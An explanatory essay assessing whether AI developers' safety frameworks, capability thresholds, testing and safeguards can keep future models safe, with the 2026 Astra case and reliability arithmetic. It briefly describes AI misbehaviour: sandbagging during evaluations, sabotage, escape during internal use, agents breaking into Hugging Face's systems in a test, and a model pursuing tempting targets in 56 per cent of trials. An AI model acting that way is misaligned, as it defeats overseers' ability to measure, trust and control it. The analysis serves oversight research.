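# Whether AI developers' internal processes can keep future products safe

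## What internal safety processes are and what they are asked to ensure

AI developers test their models before releasing them. Testers ask a model for help with a biological weapon, have it try to break into computers, and watch whether it deceives the people running it. Managers then decide whether to release it. The results hold for the model that was tested, but much less well for the one that replaces it some months later, which may have abilities that nobody looked for because no earlier model had them. Yet the requirement that AI should not cause serious harm also applies to that model and the ones after it.

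Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the general trend of improvement in AI is predictable, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Crash tests on last year's car would then be a poor guide to the safety of this year's.

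Nobody can test a model before it exists, but the company that will build it already has staff, habits and rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating developers instead of models, because frontier companies change far more slowly than the systems they make. They compare banks with drug makers. A drug that has left the factory will not usually become riskier because of something the firm does afterwards, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. American law accordingly regulates drugs one by one and banks largely as firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan liken frontier AI to banking. In their view, safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. Testing models will not reveal that a developer guards a dangerous algorithm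 badly or has quietly abolished an internal check.

Their point about slow change, though, applies only to who the companies are and how much they spend. A company can stay the same in these respects from year to year and still rewrite its safety rules quickly.

### The terms

An *internal safety process* is the set of procedures an AI developer uses to find, assess and reduce the risks of its own systems, and to decide whether to go on. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compared UK rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services with the EU's AI Act. They found that all four regimes expect firms to govern themselves in much the same way: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then correct and improve. A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a model, from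 training it to refuse certain requests to restricting access to the files that contain it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

A *safety requirement* is a condition that an AI system must meet, set by a law, a technical standard or the developer itself. Requirements are often vague about how much risk is too much, which limits what a process can ensure. Developers commonly promise to keep risk "acceptable", but the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no consensus on what level is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it graded less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the company's thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

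A developer's *safety framework* is the published document in which it explains how it will manage severe risks. Companies have their own names for it, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A company's internal process can differ from its published framework, and the framework may omit much of what decides the outcome, such as who may overrule a tester and how many days are allowed for testing.

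*Internal deployment* means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. An *accountability measure* is anything that makes a developer answer to others for its conduct, such as a duty to disclose, an audit, a regulator, or the prospect of a lawsuit.

### Testing the meal and inspecting the kitchen

Accountability measures can be *outcome rules*, which apply to a company's product or the harm it causes, or *process rules*, which apply to how the company works. A health inspector applies an outcome rule by taking a plate of chicken from a restaurant to a laboratory and counting the bacteria. The inspector applies a process rule by checking the thermometer in the restaurant's refrigerator and asking the cook what happens when it reads too high. The laboratory result is firm, but it covers only one plate. The kitchen inspection supports inferences about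 meals that nobody has cooked yet, though it doesn't prove that any single meal is clean.

For roughly this reason, food regulators moved towards controlling how food is made. They had long relied on sanitation inspections and tests of finished products, but contaminated food kept getting through, as Food Safety Magazine recounts. Under the approach that followed, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the manufacturer identifies where in production a hazard can arise and controls it there. Food Safety Magazine's *Lights, Camera, HACCP!* (2004) describes this as a change from detecting defects in finished food to preventing hazards. In 1990, Fred Shank of the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted in Food Engineering, explained that the agency would review a manufacturer's operating procedures and selectively audit its records, using laboratory analysis as verification. Tests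 of AI models have a similar role. They are steps within the internal safety process, and their results are evidence of whether it works.

The kitchen analogy is weakest for future products, where AI developers most need it, because a kitchen will cook much the same dishes next year. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it modelled its own scheme on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The highest laboratory levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic (2023) called the result "building the airplane while flying it".

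### What "ensure" would take

A process can ensure that future products meet a requirement only if it still works on the new system (it is *valid*), people carry it out (it is *followed*), and nobody weakens it in the meantime (it is *durable*). Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Failures of validity are the hardest to notice, because they can happen even when everyone does their job. FDA guidance on reviewing food safety plans gives the example of a plan that has the manager check the temperature of hot food once a day. The manager can follow the plan exactly, and bacteria may still grow to dangerous levels between checks. Similarly, suppose an AI developer measures hacking ability with hour-long tasks. The test worked well when models could not stay on task for more than an hour, but the newest model can work for days and hand out subtasks to copies of itself.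 The testers run the old test carefully under unchanged rules, the score comes out below the threshold, and the company releases a model that could break into a hospital's network over a weekend.

A second imaginary developer has tests that would catch the danger. Its framework requires that an independent team have three weeks to test every model before release. Then a competitor announces a launch date, managers cut the three weeks to four days, the testers skip the longest tests, and someone signs the form anyway. The published framework has not changed, and the process it describes was valid and durable, but the company did not follow it.

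Suppose instead that a developer has good tests and its staff run them in full. The new model crosses a capability threshold above which the framework forbids release without certain safeguards, and the safeguards are not ready. A week before launch, the company raises the threshold, so it complies with the new rule. The tests still detect the capability as well as before, but the framework no longer requires anyone to act on the result.

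Checking these conditions takes different kinds of evidence. Judging whether a process is valid takes technical evidence about the new model, while judging whether staff followed it takes records and witnesses, most of them inside the company. Durability looks easiest to check from outside, since anyone can compare two published versions of a framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening.

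Validity and durability are in tension. The developer with the one-hour hacking test should have rewritten it. OpenAI (2025) describes its framework as a "living document", and all twelve company frameworks in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provide for their own revision. But a developer that can repair a test can also raise an inconvenient threshold. Durability is therefore best read as a requirement to preserve the level of protection, not the wording. A revision meets this requirement if it leaves future models with no more residual risk than the old rule would have allowed, and someone has to be in a position to judge whether it does.

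### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea dates from September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR listed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, METR was already concerned with whether the process would be followed and would last. It asked how a developer makes sure that it carries out its commitments as intended, how others can verify this, and how the developer avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy. METR also worried about validity, writing that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and that success in building tests that reliably catch early warning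 signs was not assured.

METR also suggested an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue its work if it judged the risk from its competitors' progress unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that continuing was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and intended the policies as a first step, not a substitute for regulation.

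Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023. Its commitments related mainly to "future more powerful versions of Claude", the company's model. Anthropic undertook to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to comply with the corresponding safety procedures. It defined safety levels only for its current models and the next step up, and promised to define each further level before reaching it, reasoning that definitions written too early would almost certainly become outdated. The policy therefore committed Anthropic to a process for writing the requirements for more distant models, but did not yet include those requirements.

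That autumn the British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. On 27 October it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine processes that it did not require developers to adopt, including model evaluations, security for model files and controls on training data. At the summit Amodei called policies like Anthropic's a prototype for regulation. In December OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded each model's risk after safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or below and continue developing only those rated "high" or below.

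At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A few had already begun such work on their own initiative. The sixteen, which included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. It would go ahead with a system only if it assessed that residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme case it would not develop or deploy the system at all.

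All three conditions have some counterpart in the Seoul text. The companies promised that they would keep investing in their ability to assess risk, would assign roles and resources for carrying out the commitments, and would give public reasons if their approach changed. But each company set its own thresholds, with outside input, and judged for itself whether it had stayed below them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

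California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that three US states have passed laws on such frameworks. As legal deadlines approached, five leading developers issued fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says these still have "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. ARI also points out that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

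### Models that never reach a customer

Rules for products usually take effect when a product reaches the market, so a test tied to sale or release never takes place for a model that its developer uses only in-house. Developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) leaves open whether the EU's AI Act covers such use.

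In-house models can also be riskier than the versions on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may have access to the company's code and permission to launch training runs, and staff may be able to change its instructions. Internal use doesn't bring the user complaints, outside research and press attention that follow a public release, and outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose. Until the model is released, if it ever is, the developer's own process may be the only safety check on it.

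The early documents anticipated risks from internal use. METR held that a developer should not deploy a model, even internally, if the developer cannot stop it from helping users, including internal ones, make biological weapons. Anthropic counted a model escaping during internal use as a risk.

Internal deployment also affects future products, because developers use their current models to build the next ones. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment feeds into everything a company later sells, citing Amodei's description of Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Ball and Ramakrishnan consider what happens if the model doing this work is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developer did not intend. It might create new models, update existing ones or monitor the company's security, and the failure would then spread well beyond the original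 model. A flaw that the internal process missed in a model used only inside the company could therefore end up in a product used by millions, and product testing would have to find it.

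## How a safety framework is meant to carry over from one model to the next

A safety framework can apply to models that don't exist yet because its main rules refer to abilities rather than named models. OpenAI, for example, has rules for any model, current or future, that can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Each developer works through a cycle in which it identifies the risks, sets capability thresholds, tests the model, chooses safeguards, judges the residual risk, decides whether to proceed, monitors the result and revises the framework. It repeats the cycle when it has a new model or when a scheduled date arrives.

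Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and covers compliance with Californian and European law. But OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with eleven others.

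### Naming the risks and setting the thresholds

OpenAI's staff first decide which dangerous abilities to follow closely. They make an ability a "Tracked Category" only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, staff write a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves each threat model. OpenAI reconsiders the list periodically, or when it learns "significant new information".

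The requirement that a risk be measurable matters for future models because the least understood dangers will not meet it. OpenAI keeps several of these on a separate research list without capability thresholds. They include a model's ability to act alone for long periods, hide its capabilities during tests (sandbagging) and undermine its own safeguards. Evidence of such abilities can still change how OpenAI treats a model. If testers find sandbagging, for example, they must either overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

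Anthropic sets thresholds for four dangers. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second is that it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a team would need to design new ones. The third is that AI systems in positions of trust might commit sabotage, and the fourth is that AI might automate research so thoroughly that progress speeds up dramatically. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattack. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

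OpenAI's thresholds have two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal. OpenAI published this definition in April 2025, when it said it had no model at that level.

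A few thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Because this test would confirm the danger only months after it began, OpenAI pairs it with an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year bigger computers and better methods together multiply the effective scale of AI systems by 9. A year of doubled progress would then multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), as two normal years would, not by 18. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

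The companies differ most over what to do above thresholds that no model has yet reached. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of three areas, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had no such standard, so stopping was the default. Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level would need, but now considers such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument that a developer should be able to make, such as a "strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. But it presents these as recommendations to the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does promise a set of plans, which are more modest for the higher thresholds. Google DeepMind links its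 thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to grades of security against theft, but in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, the stronger security is only "recommended".

### Testing and retesting

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests any agent (a model that acts on its own with software tools) that substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only staff will use it. An old model needs new tests if OpenAI changes the ways people can use it enough that the earlier reports no longer apply. If a model stayed below High, smaller versions of it normally need no further safeguards. If it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

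OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results in a Capabilities Report, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or orders a "deep dive" with human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

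*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic publishes its main document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It gives test results for each model, the safeguards in place and Anthropic's reasoning about the remaining risk. It also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports. This always includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

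Anthropic does not have to publish a new Risk Report for every model it releases. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model it keeps in-house, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It has no deadline for making that determination.

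How often a developer retests matters because a model can cross a threshold between tests. METR's list of common elements of safety frameworks includes concrete timelines for evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for committing to a regular schedule. Among the exceptions, Naver promised new tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and Anthropic's 2025 policy set intervals in both months and growth in computing power.

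Developers have also tried safety margins, with less success. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin of scale between the models it tested and the level of danger, so that a somewhat larger model would still be safe. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The current policy contains neither the sixfold margin nor the retesting interval based on computing power. OpenAI takes a looser precaution by starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding.

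### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or seems about to, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm. For each one, OpenAI picks safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a level they must reach. A malicious user might get help from the model, so OpenAI can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious use, or give access only to people it trusts. The model might also do harm on its own, so OpenAI can try to show that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would catch it in time.

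OpenAI staff describe the safeguards, their measured effect and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The company expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. This saves work and preserves what the company has learned, but a safeguard that worked for one model may not work for the next if that model is much better at hacking. The framework provides for this by no longer accepting an old report once the new model could cross a threshold whose risks the report does not address.

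Most of the specific safeguards are in an appendix of examples, which OpenAI says is not a definitive list. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the company with covering the risk of misaligned models during internal use. But it objects that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The objection is fair, since the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability or other measure by which an outsider could tell whether they do.

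Anthropic's current safeguards against weapons misuse include classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least this strong as its models change. A second public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out longer-term goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic promises to report publicly whether it has met them. Some of these goals are for models much more capable than today's. For instance, Anthropic wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for misconduct by people or AI systems.

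The goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has missed it. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching several ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it retains user data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. Both achievements were early steps, so they are weak evidence that the protections will be ready when a future model needs them.

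When Anthropic judges residual risk, it assesses each danger, then the overall risk, and then explains whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's abilities against the measured strength of its safeguards. Both companies also consider their competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, find that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a risk that other developers already impose. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on that argument to proceed, its Risk Report must also cover what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its judgement. The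 protection around a future model can therefore depend on what other companies have done by then.

### Deciding, monitoring and revising

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

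Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the comparison with competitors plays a major role. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

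Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model above the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, in which case it will delay until its own protections are as good. In the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it keeps the right to pause.

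Monitoring connects one round of assessment to the next. In each new Risk Report, Anthropic has to record where its practice departed from the previous report and review decisions to put powerful models into internal use between reports. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that a safeguard is failing, it checks the information and reviews whether its safeguards are still sufficient. Google DeepMind's wording is looser. It says its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary".

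The last step in the cycle is revising the framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and company leaders decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

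### The Astra case

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not wait for proof, nor could it under its framework, which calls for extra safeguards during development as soon as the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

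OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's files. OpenAI also placed monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing, to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

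OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how its safety measures used computing power and delayed work. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI expected staff to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, but that pause is not evidence that the threshold worked, because it followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

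On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently published flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, the model broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also chained several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

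OpenAI required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by Astra itself. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of detection backed up those refusals, and only a small group of testers would at first have access for advanced security work. To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra did so in none.

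In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, although a new round of attempts to break them was still under way. It gave no minimum passing score for either result, so readers cannot tell whether 80 per cent would have been enough.

The case gives more support to the idea of thresholds than to the safeguards behind them. OpenAI had written its definition of Critical about sixteen months earlier, before any such model existed. When one arrived, its testers could recognise it, and the company applied the definition without softening it. But OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed in the same few weeks that it was preparing Astra for release. It did not stop all development of Astra, and some training continued under the new controls. This is compatible with the rule to halt only if OpenAI had specified an adequate standard by the time the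 rule applied, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

OpenAI also had not finished the framework revision it had expected to make first, and on 18 August it was still promising one. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, it had set out protections for each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. If OpenAI makes the documentation requirement binding, its next models will be formally checked during training.

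### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues assessed what each company's published framework commits it to do, taking the text at face value. Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent on one it meets in exemplary fashion. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The four groups of criteria count equally, and the last column of the table combines the best score any company reached on each criterion.

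| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic came first, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. G42 came third with 24 per cent, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. In the last column, the figure for the best risk-analysis practices combined looks too low. The correct figure must be more than 28 per cent, because OpenAI alone scored 28 and others beat it on some of the criteria. On security thresholds, for example, G42 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI 10.

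For future products, the most worrying result is that no company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Thresholds, tests and safeguards all depend on identifying the risk first, so a model with an unforeseen dangerous ability could pass every later step. Stelling and colleagues also found almost nothing on how developers would show that an advanced model will not escape their control, with a median score of 6 per cent. No company demonstrated that its safeguards would be strong enough for its own thresholds, or promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

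These scores measure companies' documents, which can differ from their practice. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report, despite a commitment to share test results. A developer also earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice, so the gap between 18 and 51 per cent, which companies could close by copying one another, is more informative than the distance to 100.

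Anthropic's score applies to its policy of May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026, and the new policy could score higher or lower. It adds regular Risk Reports in which Anthropic explicitly weighs risks and benefits, which should count in its favor under the criteria. But Anthropic received full marks for retesting intervals that the policy no longer contains, and it has turned some of its firmest promises about future models into recommendations for the industry.

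## What a good record says about the next, more capable model

Suppose a developer has released twenty models under the same framework. Its staff carried out every step, and none of the models has caused serious harm. The developer now has a more capable model, and its managers cite the record as a reason to trust the process again. Whether they are right depends on the condition of validity, which is that procedures that worked for the old models still work for the new one.

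Safety engineers were arguing about a similar question by the early 1990s. Aircraft, trains and power stations relied on software that nobody could test long enough to prove safe, so certifiers also looked at how companies had written it.

### Process evidence and product evidence

*Product evidence* consists of facts about the finished system, such as its test results, while *process evidence* consists of facts about how people built and checked it. Testing can provide only limited product evidence about rare failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer who knows nothing else about the program should expect an even chance that it fails within the next 1,000 hours. The target most often quoted for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per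 billion hours. Engineers relying on testing alone would have to run the program for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years on one machine, to have even odds that it would run another billion hours without failing.

Aviation certifiers accepted that they could not verify such figures for software, so they asked for good practice and documentation instead. In his talk *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby summed up the attitude behind such standards: since we can't demonstrate how well we have done, we will "show how hard we've tried".

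*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, makes the main case against relying on good practice. A factory that makes a million identical bolts can test a few hundred to infer how good its process is, and therefore how good the untested bolts are. A software company rarely makes the same thing twice, so it can't make the same inference. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable. In its view, even the best possible process can produce seriously flawed software.

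The committee also saw a danger that companies would complete every step in a standard and then declare their software dependable without direct evidence. It separately noted that a specification can differ from what people need the software to do. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind at Warsaw. The plane slid on the wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust engaged, then ran off the end, and a pilot died. As specified, the software had blocked reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which its designers had taken as the sign that a plane was on the ground. Engineers who checked the program against that specification would have found nothing wrong. AI testers who carefully check a model against a badly chosen threshold could miss a problem in the same way.

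Yet the same National Research Council committee thought the excellent record of avionics software was probably due in large part to the industry's safety culture, with its close attention to detail and strong aversion to risk. Much of the benefit of the aviation standard DO-178B may come from the culture that its strict rules encourage. This is an argument for process rules, but AI developers would need to show that their own rules have the same effect on their staff.

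Other safety researchers use evidence about the process and the product together. Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments*, warned that weak assurance of the process can undermine even strong evidence about the product. A test result is weak evidence if nobody knows which version the testers ran, or whether they adjusted the test until the system passed. Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly, in *Using Process Models in System Assurance*, likewise hold that a compelling justification of a critical system must cover both its technical properties and the processes behind it. The National Research Council's committee also accepted process evidence for this purpose, for instance to show that the software in use is the software that engineers tested.

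When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it measured what the model could do and also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Helping outsiders decide whether to believe a test of the new model seems to be the most defensible use of process evidence, but such evidence can't replace the test. A bad process should reduce trust much more than a good one increases it.

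### What twenty clean releases show

Some simple arithmetic shows how weak that reason is. Assume that each release carries a 1 per cent chance that testers miss a serious danger, and that the releases are independent. The probability that all fifty of the next fifty releases are clean is then

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61 per cent.

A developer that is right 99 times in 100 still has a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one serious danger over fifty releases.

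In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rate from the record. If the process misses a danger in a fraction *p* of releases, the probability of twenty clean releases in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. At any higher rate, such a run would be less than 5 per cent likely, so statisticians call 14 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The developer therefore can't rule out from this record that the process misses a danger in one release out of every eight. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 clean releases, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At one release a month, that would take about 25 years.

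Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from a different direction. They asked how far an observer should trust a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, if the observer began with no idea how reliable it was. The expected chance of success next time is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After twenty successes this is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5 per cent chance that the next product fails. This is lower than the 14 per cent upper bound because it averages over all the error rates that could have produced the record, while the upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. An observer who already believed strongly in the method would be more confident, but mainly because of that prior belief, and one more success would add almost nothing to it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such beliefs were usually justified, because software engineers had often made strong claims for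 their methods with little evidence.

These sums also make the developer's record look better than it is, because they count a release as clean if no harm has come to light. A missed danger can stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large computer systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Similarly, a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody discovers until someone with bad intentions looks for it, and until then the developer wrongly counts the release as a success.

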